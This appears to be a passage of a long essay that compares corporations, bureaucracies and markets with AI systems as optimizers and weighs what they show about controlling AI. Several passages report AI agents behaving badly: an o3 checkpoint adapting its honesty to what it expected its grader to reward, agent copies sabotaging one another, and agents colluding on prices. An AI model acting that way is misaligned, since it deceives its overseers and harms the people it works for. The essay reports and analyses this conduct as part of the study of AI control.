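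Jensen and Meckling thought that many readers had misunderstood Simon. They read satisficing as maximizing that takes into account the costs of gathering information and making decisions. The distinction matters here because a firm that aims for only 10 percent will stop at 10 percent, while a firm that stops because further searching costs too much will start again once searching gets cheaper. Cheap AI is likely to lower that cost.

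Their own theory turns attention to managers, who face shareholders across a principal–agent problem. Consider a manager who owns a whole company and pays for every dollar of a lavish office. If she sells 40 percent of the shares, the new shareholders bear 40 cents of each dollar and she still gets all of the office. Shareholders can pay auditors to watch her, and she can accept restrictions to reassure them, but normally neither remedy is complete. Jensen and Meckling add up the damage:

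agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Bonding costs are what the manager spends on giving guarantees, and the residual loss is the harm to shareholders that remains after both sides take sensible precautions. The same problem arises at every level of an organisation. A well-known example is the East India Company, whose employees traded on their own account.

Jensen and Meckling conclude that it is a mistake to ask what the firm's objective is. They describe the firm as a legal fiction through which many people make contracts with one another, and compare its behaviour to that of a market, where an outcome emerges from conflicting aims. They say that we seldom mistake the wheat market for a person, but often make this mistake about organisations. On their account, only the individuals involved have goals, including the shareholders' interest in paying managers to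 raise profits.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the same theory to software that acts on a user's behalf. In one example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which methods are forbidden. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act at unprecedented speed and make decisions people cannot interpret.

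The theories of the firm conflict less in practice than on paper. A secure monopoly has plenty of money to spend on lavish offices or on keeping the peace between departments, but a company with many rivals has little to spare. All the theories fit Stross's point that a company has to bring in enough money to keep going. How much more it tries to make depends on competition and on how owners pay and supervise managers.

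### What a bureaucracy pursues

A government department has no profit figure, so its goal is harder to identify. In *Economy and Society* (published posthumously in 1922), the German sociologist Max Weber described officials who apply general rules without affection or hatred, keep written files and do not own their posts. He was struck by how little such a bureaucracy depends on who is in charge. An occupying army can replace the top officials and the rest will carry on working. This reverses the staff-replacement case, because the staff stay and the purpose changes. Such a bureaucracy is a tool, and any goal it has is that of whoever currently controls it.

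The American sociologist Robert Merton explained in "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940) how such a tool can go wrong. An organisation that needs reliable officials trains and promotes people who stick to the rules. These officials come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even when this defeats the purpose. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had been in Antarctica on an American expedition and so had not lived in the United States continuously for five years.

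This is misalignment, since the outcome served neither the legislature nor the applicant. But the officials were not trying to keep the number of citizens down or seeking out other applicants to reject. When officials treat a rule as an end in itself, they do harm in the cases that happen to fall under it, but they do not devise new methods when someone finds a way around it.

The economist William Niskanen proposed a bureaucracy that does pursue something. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) he assumed that officials' pay, power and reputation all rise with their bureau's budget, so they try to make it as large as possible. Let *Q* be the bureau's output. Suppose the legislature would pay at most *aQ* − *bQ*² for it, and producing it costs *cQ* + *dQ*². The legislature gains most where the gap between these amounts is widest:

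*Q** = (*a* − *c*) / 2(*b* + *d*)

The bureau knows its costs and the legislature does not. It can therefore ask for everything the output is worth and keep expanding until that sum only just covers the cost:

*Q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b* + *d*)

This is exactly twice the output that would serve the legislature best, as long as the legislature still values the last unit.

The model is elegant but fits the evidence badly. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that working in a fast-growing American federal agency did little for an official's salary, which removes one of the main motives for expanding an agency. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, found that officials do tend to ask for larger budgets, but found weaker evidence that they gain much from them or can make politicians pay. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in the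 same year that senior officials would rather do interesting work in a small office close to ministers than manage a large budget. That would help explain why British civil servants resisted so little in the late 1980s, when the government moved much of their routine work into separate agencies. Niskanen himself later retreated to the claim that bureaus maximize their discretionary budget, which is what is left after paying the minimum cost of their output.

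### Coherence

Bostrom described the fear of an AI that pursues one goal consistently. Several theorems in decision theory show that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of a single quantity. One condition is that preferences do not run in a circle. Someone with circular preferences would pay a dollar to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the original apple. They would then have the same apple and three dollars less.

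A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when no member's do. Suppose three directors rank three sites for a plant in the orders X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A board that voted on one pair at a time could keep moving the plant and paying for each move.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, concludes that neither corporations nor human beings meet the conditions of these theorems. Corporations sometimes act as if they wished to survive, and sometimes as if their executives were lazy. An executive who fears personal legal liability may pass up a profit for the company.

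Organisations also depart from instrumental convergence by giving up their goals to survive, which Bostrom's paperclip machine would not do. The March of Dimes, a charity that Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio, took up birth defects instead of closing once there was a vaccine. This looks more like the behaviour of people who valued their organisation than that of an optimizer protecting its objective.

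Of the bodies considered here, a company under strong competition is probably the most coherent, because it can judge many decisions by their effect on profit and will lose ground to rivals if it doesn't. Such a company can serve its owners well and still be badly misaligned with everyone affected by its externalities. Self-serving managers make a company less coherent and less loyal to its owners, but not necessarily worse for the public. For example, the public may not be harmed if managers spend the company's money on offices. Government departments are generally less coherent, since legislatures give them several tasks and no common measure of success. Their misalignment more often takes the form of pointless rules, or of officials telling their superiors what they want to hear, as with falsified grain reports.

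An incoherent organization can still be dangerous. List recalls the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry whose sinking in the English Channel in 1987 killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it. Nobody there had a goal that required a ferry to sink. But this was passive damage in Carlsmith's sense, and better procedures could prevent a repetition without anyone having to outwit the company.

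This makes corporations an imperfect precedent for the machine Bostrom imagined. People may have managed to live with corporations partly because corporations are too disorganised to pursue profit by every available means. But real AI systems may be disorganised too. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked acquaintances to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured only impressions, though, and behaviour too complicated for an observer to follow can easily look incoherent.

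Højmark and colleagues found evidence for the opposite view. In their honesty test, how often o3 broke its promise varied with what it had learned about its grader, by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 late in training. In this narrow setting, more training made the model's behaviour depend more heavily on that one factor. If that pattern is general, AI systems may become more single-minded than companies, and judging by the record of companies will lead us to underestimate the danger.

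Even an AI system that stayed as incoherent as a company would not necessarily be as safe. Much of a company's incoherence comes from employees who have lives outside it. Arbital gives the example of tobacco companies, which have behaved terribly toward the outside world but consist entirely of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. When such people put their own interests or consciences ahead of the company, they often bring its behaviour closer to what other people want. An AI system's inconsistencies might come from gaps in its training or from conflicting instructions, and there is no particular reason to expect those to favour human interests.

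## Whether markets pursue anything

Jensen and Meckling compared the firm to the wheat market because they assumed that hardly anyone thinks a wheat market wants anything. Alexander thinks capitalism optimizes for money, so he put it in the same category as a future superintelligence. These positions are compatible, because a process can reliably produce outcomes that score well on some measure without having the score as its goal.

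In an experiment published in 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in a laboratory market with computer programs that made bids and offers at random, except that no program could trade at a loss. They then measured how much of the possible gain from trade the market achieved, where the gain is the difference between what the goods were worth to buyers and what they cost sellers. The random programs achieved about 99 percent of it, roughly as much as human traders did. This market was an optimizer by the definition used here, although none of its traders was trying to achieve anything.

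### Hayek's order without a purpose

Real traders do have aims, and the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how prices coordinate them in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes more expensive, so the people who use it economise. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes and of everything made from them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, and perhaps only a handful know why. The rest need to know only that the price has risen. A central planner would need to know what each of them knows about their own workshop, and much of this knowledge can't be put into statistics.

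Hayek thought that if somebody had designed the price mechanism, people would have acclaimed it as one of the greatest triumphs of the human mind. In his view, people stumbled on it without understanding it. He later distinguished an organisation, such as a household or a company, from the order that arises when many of them trade. An organisation can rank its ends and allocate its resources accordingly. The market order serves people who rank their ends differently. Hayek wanted to call it a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb for exchanging, because "economy" suggested a single household. In a passage from 1976 that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the day 3597* (2021) reproduces, he admits that the market does not ensure that more important needs come first, because such a system can have "no single ordering of needs". On this view, the market has no goal to achieve, just as the English language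 has none.

### What a market could be said to maximize

A system can have a direction without having a purpose. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi attributes to markets and bureaucracies an "implacable drive" to bring more and more of the world within their sphere. He considers "drive" an imperfect word, but rejects "agenda" and "purpose" as too anthropomorphic.

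Anyone who calls a market an optimizer has to say what it optimizes. For a whole economy, Pareto efficiency is a better answer than profit. Profit is a natural goal for one company, but it is a claim on goods that other people produce, and an economy gains nothing from larger claims on itself. According to the first welfare theorem, the main mathematical result in favour of markets, a market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Equilibrium means that at the going prices everyone has bought and sold as much as they want and supply equals demand. Pareto efficiency means that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

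The proof is short if people are only exchanging goods that already exist. Suppose some rearrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann would have bought her new goods already if she could have afforded them, so they must cost more than she had to spend. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as they had to spend, or they could have bought something better with the money left over. The new arrangement therefore costs more in total than the old one. But both consist of the same goods at the same prices, so they must cost the same, and no such rearrangement is possible.

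The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) lists stable preferences, equal access to information, no one-sided bargaining power and no effects on third parties, and says that the strict conditions never hold in practice. The theorem also doesn't guarantee fairness. If one person owns everything and everyone else is starving, the distribution is Pareto efficient as long as the owner would miss whatever was given away.

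In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed more exactly what a competitive market maximizes. If extra goods matter less to people the more they already have, the equilibrium gives the highest possible value of

*W* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ

Here each *u* is how well off one person is by their own standards, and each λ is that person's weight, which is one divided by the benefit they would get from an extra dollar. An extra dollar usually benefits a rich person less than a poor one, so the rich usually get more weight.

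Suppose a pharmacist has one dose of a drug. One buyer offers 100 for a cosmetic use. Another will die without the drug but can pay only 5. The cosmetic buyer gets the dose, and this is Pareto efficient, since the sick buyer cannot pay enough to compensate anyone for giving it up. If the sick buyer inherits 200 before the sale, they can outbid the other buyer and live, though nobody's needs have changed.

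This makes it hard to regard *W* as the market's goal. When circumstances change, an agent with a goal keeps the goal and looks for new means of achieving it, whereas an inheritance changes what the market maximizes. A market also does not protect *W* as Bostrom's paperclip machine would protect its goal. When a legislature taxes the rich and gives the money to the poor, it alters *W*, and trade continues with the new weights. Some of the rich may resist, but they do so to protect their own money rather than *W*. Hayek accepted that a government could guarantee a minimum income, so long as it did so outside the market.

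### Costs that prices leave out

The assumption about third parties fails whenever there is an externality. Suppose each unit a factory makes earns it 10 and costs its neighbours 15 in illness and ruined washing. Each unit leaves the factory and its neighbours 5 worse off in total, but the factory keeps producing because the neighbours' losses don't appear in its accounts. A tax of 15 per unit would make the factory lose 5 on each one, so it would stop.

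If a filter costing 4 per unit removed the harm, the factory would no longer owe the tax, so it would install the filter and keep producing at a profit of 6. The government would not need to know that such filters exist, which again illustrates Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge. But it would need to know roughly how much harm the factory does. If no filter were available and officials set the tax at 8 because they underestimated the harm, the factory would still make 2 per unit and keep producing. The neighbours could in theory pay the factory to stop instead, since any payment between 10 and 15 per unit would leave both sides better off. This might work with one neighbour, but if there were thousands, each would prefer the others to pay. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give carbon emissions as a real example and note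 that a carbon tax requires state action.

The United States tried a related remedy for sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-burning power stations that causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress set a limit on total emissions and created allowances, each of which permitted one ton. Owners who could cut emissions cheaply could sell their spare allowances to owners who couldn't. Monitors measured chimney emissions, and anyone without enough allowances paid a penalty far above the usual market price. Power stations emitted nearly 16 million tons in 1990 and about 5 million in 2010, when the limit was about 9 million. Cheaper rail freight, which had made it practical to burn low-sulphur Wyoming coal in the Midwest, also contributed to the fall, as did later regulations that were stricter than the original limit.

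The scheme also had a flaw that shows how an optimizer can meet a target without fully serving its purpose. Congress wanted less harm, but the scheme limited tons of gas, and traders found the cheapest way to meet that limit. An allowance covered a ton wherever a station released it, although a ton does more damage upwind of a large city than in empty country. The economist Ron Chan and colleagues estimated in 2018 that trading had shifted emissions toward places where they hurt more people. They estimated that this caused over $2 billion more damage to health in 2002 than if each station had kept to its own allowances, though the overall cuts did far more good than that.

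### Getting round a price cap

The test of whether the hospital supplier had a goal was how it responded to an obstacle. A government can obstruct a market by capping rents. Landlords may then stop doing repairs or charge a large fee for the keys, and tenants may sublet at the pre-cap rent. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* predicts roughly this, saying that when prices are rigid, the forces that would have changed them work through the other terms of the contract. A market therefore adjusts when obstructed, as a goal-pursuing artifact does.

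No part of the market treats the rent cap as a threat to the market and plans to remove it. Each landlord wants more rent and each tenant wants a flat. As they separately evade the cap, they produce something like the old outcome, but nobody is aiming at it. The people who benefit most from a market are often the keenest to restrict it. For example, established taxi drivers may lobby for a limit on licences.

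In 1958 Congress banned trade in onion futures, which are contracts to deliver onions later at an agreed price, after speculators had manipulated the market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange sued to stop the ban and lost, and the trade remains illegal. The exchange was an organisation with lawyers and a reason to protect its revenue, whereas the market itself could resist the ban only through people who wanted it to continue.

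### Trading halts

Trading halts are another attempt to restrain markets, and they are useful to study because much of the trading they interrupt is automated. After the 1987 stock market crash, American exchanges adopted a rule that stopped all share trading if prices fell far enough. By 2010 the first threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the index fell by at most about 9 percent, so the rule never came into effect. Much of the fall happened within minutes. In their report on this "flash crash", regulators emphasised a program that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for an investment fund. The program was set to account for 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.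 Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Later researchers have disputed how much the program contributed to the crash.

The fall in futures stopped when the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices recovered. Regulators soon introduced pauses for individual shares, and later lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a fall of 7 percent. The market-wide halt was triggered four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. The pauses for individual shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when more than a thousand occurred and traders struggled to price funds that held the paused shares. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped.

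Stross argued that the law is too slow to control fast software. The five-second pause partly answers him, because people wrote the rule in advance and a machine applied it. But the pause worked on programs that were not trying to evade it, in a market where the exchange controlled every trade. It would do little against a system that expected the pause and could act elsewhere.

### AI models as relatives of markets

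Farrell's comparison of AI with markets and bureaucracies comes from *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023), which discusses an internet joke about large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The joke depicts such a model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Lovecraft's shoggoths were artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi accept the image but describe markets and bureaucracies as the model's older cousins.

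*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) argues that markets, bureaucracies and language models all condense human knowledge and can all seem monstrous to the people they harm, but that none can make choices on its own behalf. Farrell therefore expects AI to rise up against humanity no more and no less than markets and bureaucracies already have. Shalizi's post *On Shoggothim* (2023) notes an important difference between them. Markets and bureaucracies run on human beings, while a language model takes in what human beings have produced.

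Farrell and his co-authors, who include the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, develop the comparison in their 2025 paper in *Science*. They argue that people mistake chatbots for agents, much as they do markets and states. They want the debate about risk to move from superintelligence to matters such as whether AI makes culture more uniform, whose jobs it displaces, and whether the owners of the models take most of the gains. They point out that earlier technologies of this kind acquired restraints, including libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, but only because people worked over long periods to establish them.

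*AI as social technology* (2026), also by Farrell and Shalizi, gives an example of the harm they have in mind. In nineteenth-century Chicago, buyers could trade grain by grade without inspecting it. The owners of grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into a poor batch to lift it into a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to produce similar grievances that are even harder to put into words.

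This argument is persuasive about one class of risks, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger of AI that pursues goals. A system can condense information and still have goals, as human brains do. The *Science* paper grants that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from becoming more like an agent, but treats such systems as hypothetical and far off. That judgment is outdated, since companies now run language models as agents on long tasks, and the late o3 checkpoint adapted its behaviour to what it expected its grader to reward.

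Farrell and Shalizi also say that language models are not optimizers, because the optimizing happens in training, when a separate procedure adjusts the model. The distinction is correct, but it leaves open what kind of model training produces. Natural selection has no goals, yet it produced animals that do. Something similar may happen in markets. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profitable firms survive competition whether or not anyone set out to maximize profit. A market with no goal can therefore come to consist largely of companies that behave as if they had one. Similarly, a training process with no goal can produce a model that seeks its grader's approval.

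### Markets and the five conditions

Markets do not meet one of the five conditions for a precedent, which is having goals of their own. Strictly, they therefore cannot meet the condition about divergence either, although their effects can diverge from people's interests as badly as any goal could.

Markets do only moderately well on the rest. Congress designed the market in sulphur allowances, but most markets developed without a designer. Markets are more powerful than any individual, yet a legislature can tax, pause or close a particular market, even if some illegal trade survives. The restraints used on markets could work on some AI systems. A tax on harm would influence a company that deploys AI, and perhaps an AI agent that has to cover its own costs, if someone can measure the harm and collect the tax. It might not work on a system that could falsify the measurements. Markets are therefore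 a precedent for optimizers that nobody has to outwit, while the companies that trade in them are a closer match for AI that plans.

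## How the abilities of corporations compare with those of AI systems

People may have kept control of companies partly because companies are not very good at outwitting people. If so, the history of companies gives less reason to expect that people can control AI systems that are good at it. But companies do some things far better than any individual, so some writers already call them superintelligences.

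Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

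According to AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, companies come closest to what Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, although he set the threshold above any existing organisation. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But it can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. And ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

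### Work that can be divided

Arbital bases much of its comparison on how easily a task can be divided among people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because one group can work on the wings while another works on the landing gear. A game of Go can't be divided this way. In 2010, when no program could yet beat a top professional, a company the size of Microsoft would have had no good way to play much better than its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion.

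A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much the indivisible part of a job matters. If a share *s* of the job has to happen in sequence, and *n* workers split the rest evenly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a tenth of a job must be done sequentially, ten workers can finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one worker, a thousand can finish it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish it ten times as fast. The gains are smaller if the workers lose time talking to each other.

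The best-known test of how a crowd performs at a task that needs one mind is a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played over the internet in 1999. His opponents were more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move. Four young players recommended moves, and the voters argued about them on a bulletin board and checked them with chess programs. The game began in June, and Kasparov won in October after 62 moves.

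The crowd played better than the result suggests. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the advisers, proposed its tenth move, which had not appeared in any recorded game. She kept a shared record of everyone's analysis so that people did not repeat each other's work, and the voters followed her recommendations on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, and later admitted that he had been reading the bulletin board.

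Computers have since shown that the game was still a draw after the 50th move. The crowd lost it on the 54th by voting for Krush's recommendation. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have saved the draw, but most of the voters did not recognise that it was the right one.

### Choosing the best of many ideas

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a small model of how much a company gains by asking many people for ideas. The model assumes that the quality of ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas fall between 80 and 120. The company asks a number of people and uses the best idea.

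| People asked | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

Miles reported smaller gains from a simulation, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, but these assumptions imply the higher figures above. In both sets of figures, each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before.

Miles thinks even this overestimates companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas. If any two people's ideas have a correlation of 0.75, the gains in the table halve. The company also has to pick out the best idea, and its managers can pick only what they recognise as good. Anyone can tell that a rocket design was bad after the rocket explodes, but telling from the blueprints takes nearly as much skill as designing a rocket that works.

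In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that a commentator at first thought was a mistake. If an employee had suggested that move to a company playing Go, the managers would probably have rejected it. A company can therefore use an idea only if a person can think of it and the people in charge can see its merit.

A company is less limited by its employees' ability to recognize a good idea when the idea is easy to check. It can try two prices in different towns and see which brings more sales without understanding why. A proof checker, a program that tests each logical step, can verify a proof that no employee could follow. But a company usually gets only one attempt at a merger, so it has to judge the plan in advance.

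In the same model, a single AI system whose ordinary idea scored 165 would equal the thousand-person company. A thousand copies of it would average about 230, slightly better than the whole of humanity, if their ideas varied as much as people's do. At present, their ideas probably vary less. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When the researchers asked another group to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program.

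### Speed

Miles distinguishes two kinds of speed. Throughput is how much work gets done in a given time, and latency is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. A hard disk sent by post has high throughput because it carries a lot of data, but poor latency because it takes days to arrive. Companies are similar. An insurer may settle a million claims a month and still take a year to change its claims policy, because the change must pass through a series of people who each think at human speed. Miles believes governments can control companies in large part because companies react slowly, which is close to Stross's view.

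Software can have both high throughput and low latency. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. In September 2026, a system of AI agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents did this. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof, and they finished it 88 hours after the company launched the first agents.

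Ten thousand people working for 88 hours would put in about 440 years of full-time work, but no company could hire and brief that many people within a week. Each agent was also fast. The effort produced about 130 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the successful group wrote nearly all of these, each agent averaged around 40 tokens a second for the full 88 hours, roughly ten times as fast as a person talks. Another OpenAI model then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify, so the company didn't have to rely on a person to recognise that it was right.

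People still directed the work, much as managers would in a very large research department. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. After nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems. They used an AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

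The origin of the idea is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been doing closely related research, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted the effort, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The answer affects how much credit the agents deserve for the approach, but not how quickly they carried it out.

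In a footnote four years earlier, Grace explained why results like this one matter for the comparison. If a few mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and no individual can solve a 10, then humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI system that can would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but on this measure it would have overtaken everyone at once. Employing more people therefore offers little protection against a more capable mind on tasks that depend on a single mind.

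### How well AI agents work together

Arbital contrasts companies with a hypothetical machine that can run any number of perfectly cooperative copies of itself. Existing AI agents fall far short of this, and many of their difficulties are also common among office workers.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents in 260 configurations, keeping the computing budget equal. In the best result, a team did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts. In the worst, a team did 70 percent worse at planning in a game where each step depends on earlier ones. The airliner and the game of Go differ in the same way. Errors increased about 17-fold in teams that simply pooled their members' separate work, and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked it.

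Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the cost of splitting up information that one agent could have used alone. They gave 11 models 32 puzzles and calculated

tax = score of one model with all the facts − score of two copies with part of the facts each

Although the two copies could exchange messages freely, the weakest models lost roughly half their score by working in pairs. The copies invented facts that neither of them had, failed to ask for facts they lacked, or accepted a partner's answer without working it out again. More capable models lost steadily less, and instructions to avoid these mistakes removed a substantial part of the loss.

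Anthropic found a similar problem in groups of four AI agents that had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among them. Groups running Mythos 5, the strongest model in the comparison, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human committees make the same mistake, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

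Larger groups are also harder to coordinate, because the number of pairs who may need to communicate grows faster than the number of workers. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. The software engineer Fred Brooks used this arithmetic in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies the idea to teams of AI agents. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, so most pairs of agents cannot have messaged each other individually.

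One remedy is for agents to consult a common archive instead of each other, as Weber's officials did more slowly with written files. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a searchable archive for agents. Each search returns a limited number of messages, however many agents are writing, and gives priority to messages that other agents have built on. The agents had to find contradictions that the researchers had planted in software manuals. One agent running Claude Sonnet 5 found 10.6 percent of them, and eight found 57.5 percent. In further tests, the system kept improving up to 128 agents.

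Identical copies of an AI model don't always cooperate either. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they began locking each other out and shutting down each other's programs. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. The sales and finance departments that Cyert and March describe also have incompatible instructions, but their staff are less likely to sabotage each other's work.

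These failures give little reason to expect AI teams to stay clumsy, because stronger models generally did better and most of the experiments used weaker models than the one OpenAI ran in September. But Anthropic's researchers doubt that intelligence automatically leads to cooperation. Some of their most capable models locked the other agents out before making peace with them. OpenAI's agents also had an unusually favourable task, because they shared one goal and could test whether a proof worked.

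### Copying and self-improvement

A company that wants another engineer as good as its best one has to find, persuade and train another person, whereas the owner of an AI system can run another copy for the price of the computing, although the total cost can be large. OpenAI reports that its agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, more than twice what they used on Navier–Stokes.

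Copies also have the same faults. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system that could handle only a few at a time. They all began asking again and again, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A varied workforce would be less likely to make the same bad decision at once.

Companies can do little to improve the thinking they depend on, because most of it happens in employees' brains. They can train people and reorganise departments, but Arbital observes that attempts to improve often end in more bureaucracy. Very few companies have even adopted prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Arbital suggests that the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

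OpenAI, in contrast, replaced the model behind its agents with a further-trained version while they were working on the problem. This was like a company retraining its entire staff within a week, in the middle of a project. OpenAI did the training, so the agents were not improving themselves. Whether AI systems will soon improve themselves quickly is a separate question, and Grace points out that a feedback loop can be slow. For example, technology has been helping people improve technology for centuries.

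### Strategy and predictability

Arbital likens corporate strategy to Go rather than to aircraft design. A company's strategy is usually worse than its cleverest employee could devise, and outsiders can often see a better one. When a company does something stupid, its share price often falls, which means investors spotted a mistake the board missed. Miles likewise thinks companies outsmart their rivals mainly when a few unusually clever people make the decisions. A regulator or competitor with good staff therefore has a reasonable chance of out-thinking even a very large company, especially one whose departments have different goals.

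It also has a reasonable chance of guessing what the company will do, because people make the company's plans and other people can imagine them. The main exception is a company whose researchers have discovered something that nobody outside knows. A much more capable AI system could be harder to predict, just as you can't predict every move of a much better chess player unless you can play as well as they do. The system might use methods that no person had ever considered, as AlphaGo did in the game of Go.

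So far, agents have used recognisably human strategies on each other. Anthropic set up a market where three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After losing the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. In some runs of the programming conflict, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter by comparing the languages' speed in a contest, and one agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. An experienced regulator would recognise both tactics, but perhaps not in time to stop them.

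### What companies have and AI systems lack

Companies own property, sign contracts, go to court, employ staff and lobby legislatures. AI systems do none of this in their own right. An AI agent may spend money from a company's account, but the company can revoke its access to the account.

Grace thinks that intelligence alone has rarely decided who holds power, and that other factors matter more than the usual argument about AI allows. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. His advantage comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from the society that lets him use it. Intelligence also helps less than one might expect within a society. Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a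 year more than people of average intelligence, which is far from enough to dominate the world. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still needed the work of a hundred thousand people after the mathematician John von Neumann joined it.

One objection is that people are too similar in intelligence for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace replies that, at least in chess, the gap between the best and worst human players may be about as large as the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random.

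Grace's argument is strong against the idea that one system slightly cleverer than a person could quickly take over the world, but weaker against large numbers of such systems, because 10,000 agents working together are much more like the Manhattan Project than like von Neumann. She accepts that a group the size of a society might achieve as much as a society does, and she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. The current evidence on coordination is mixed.

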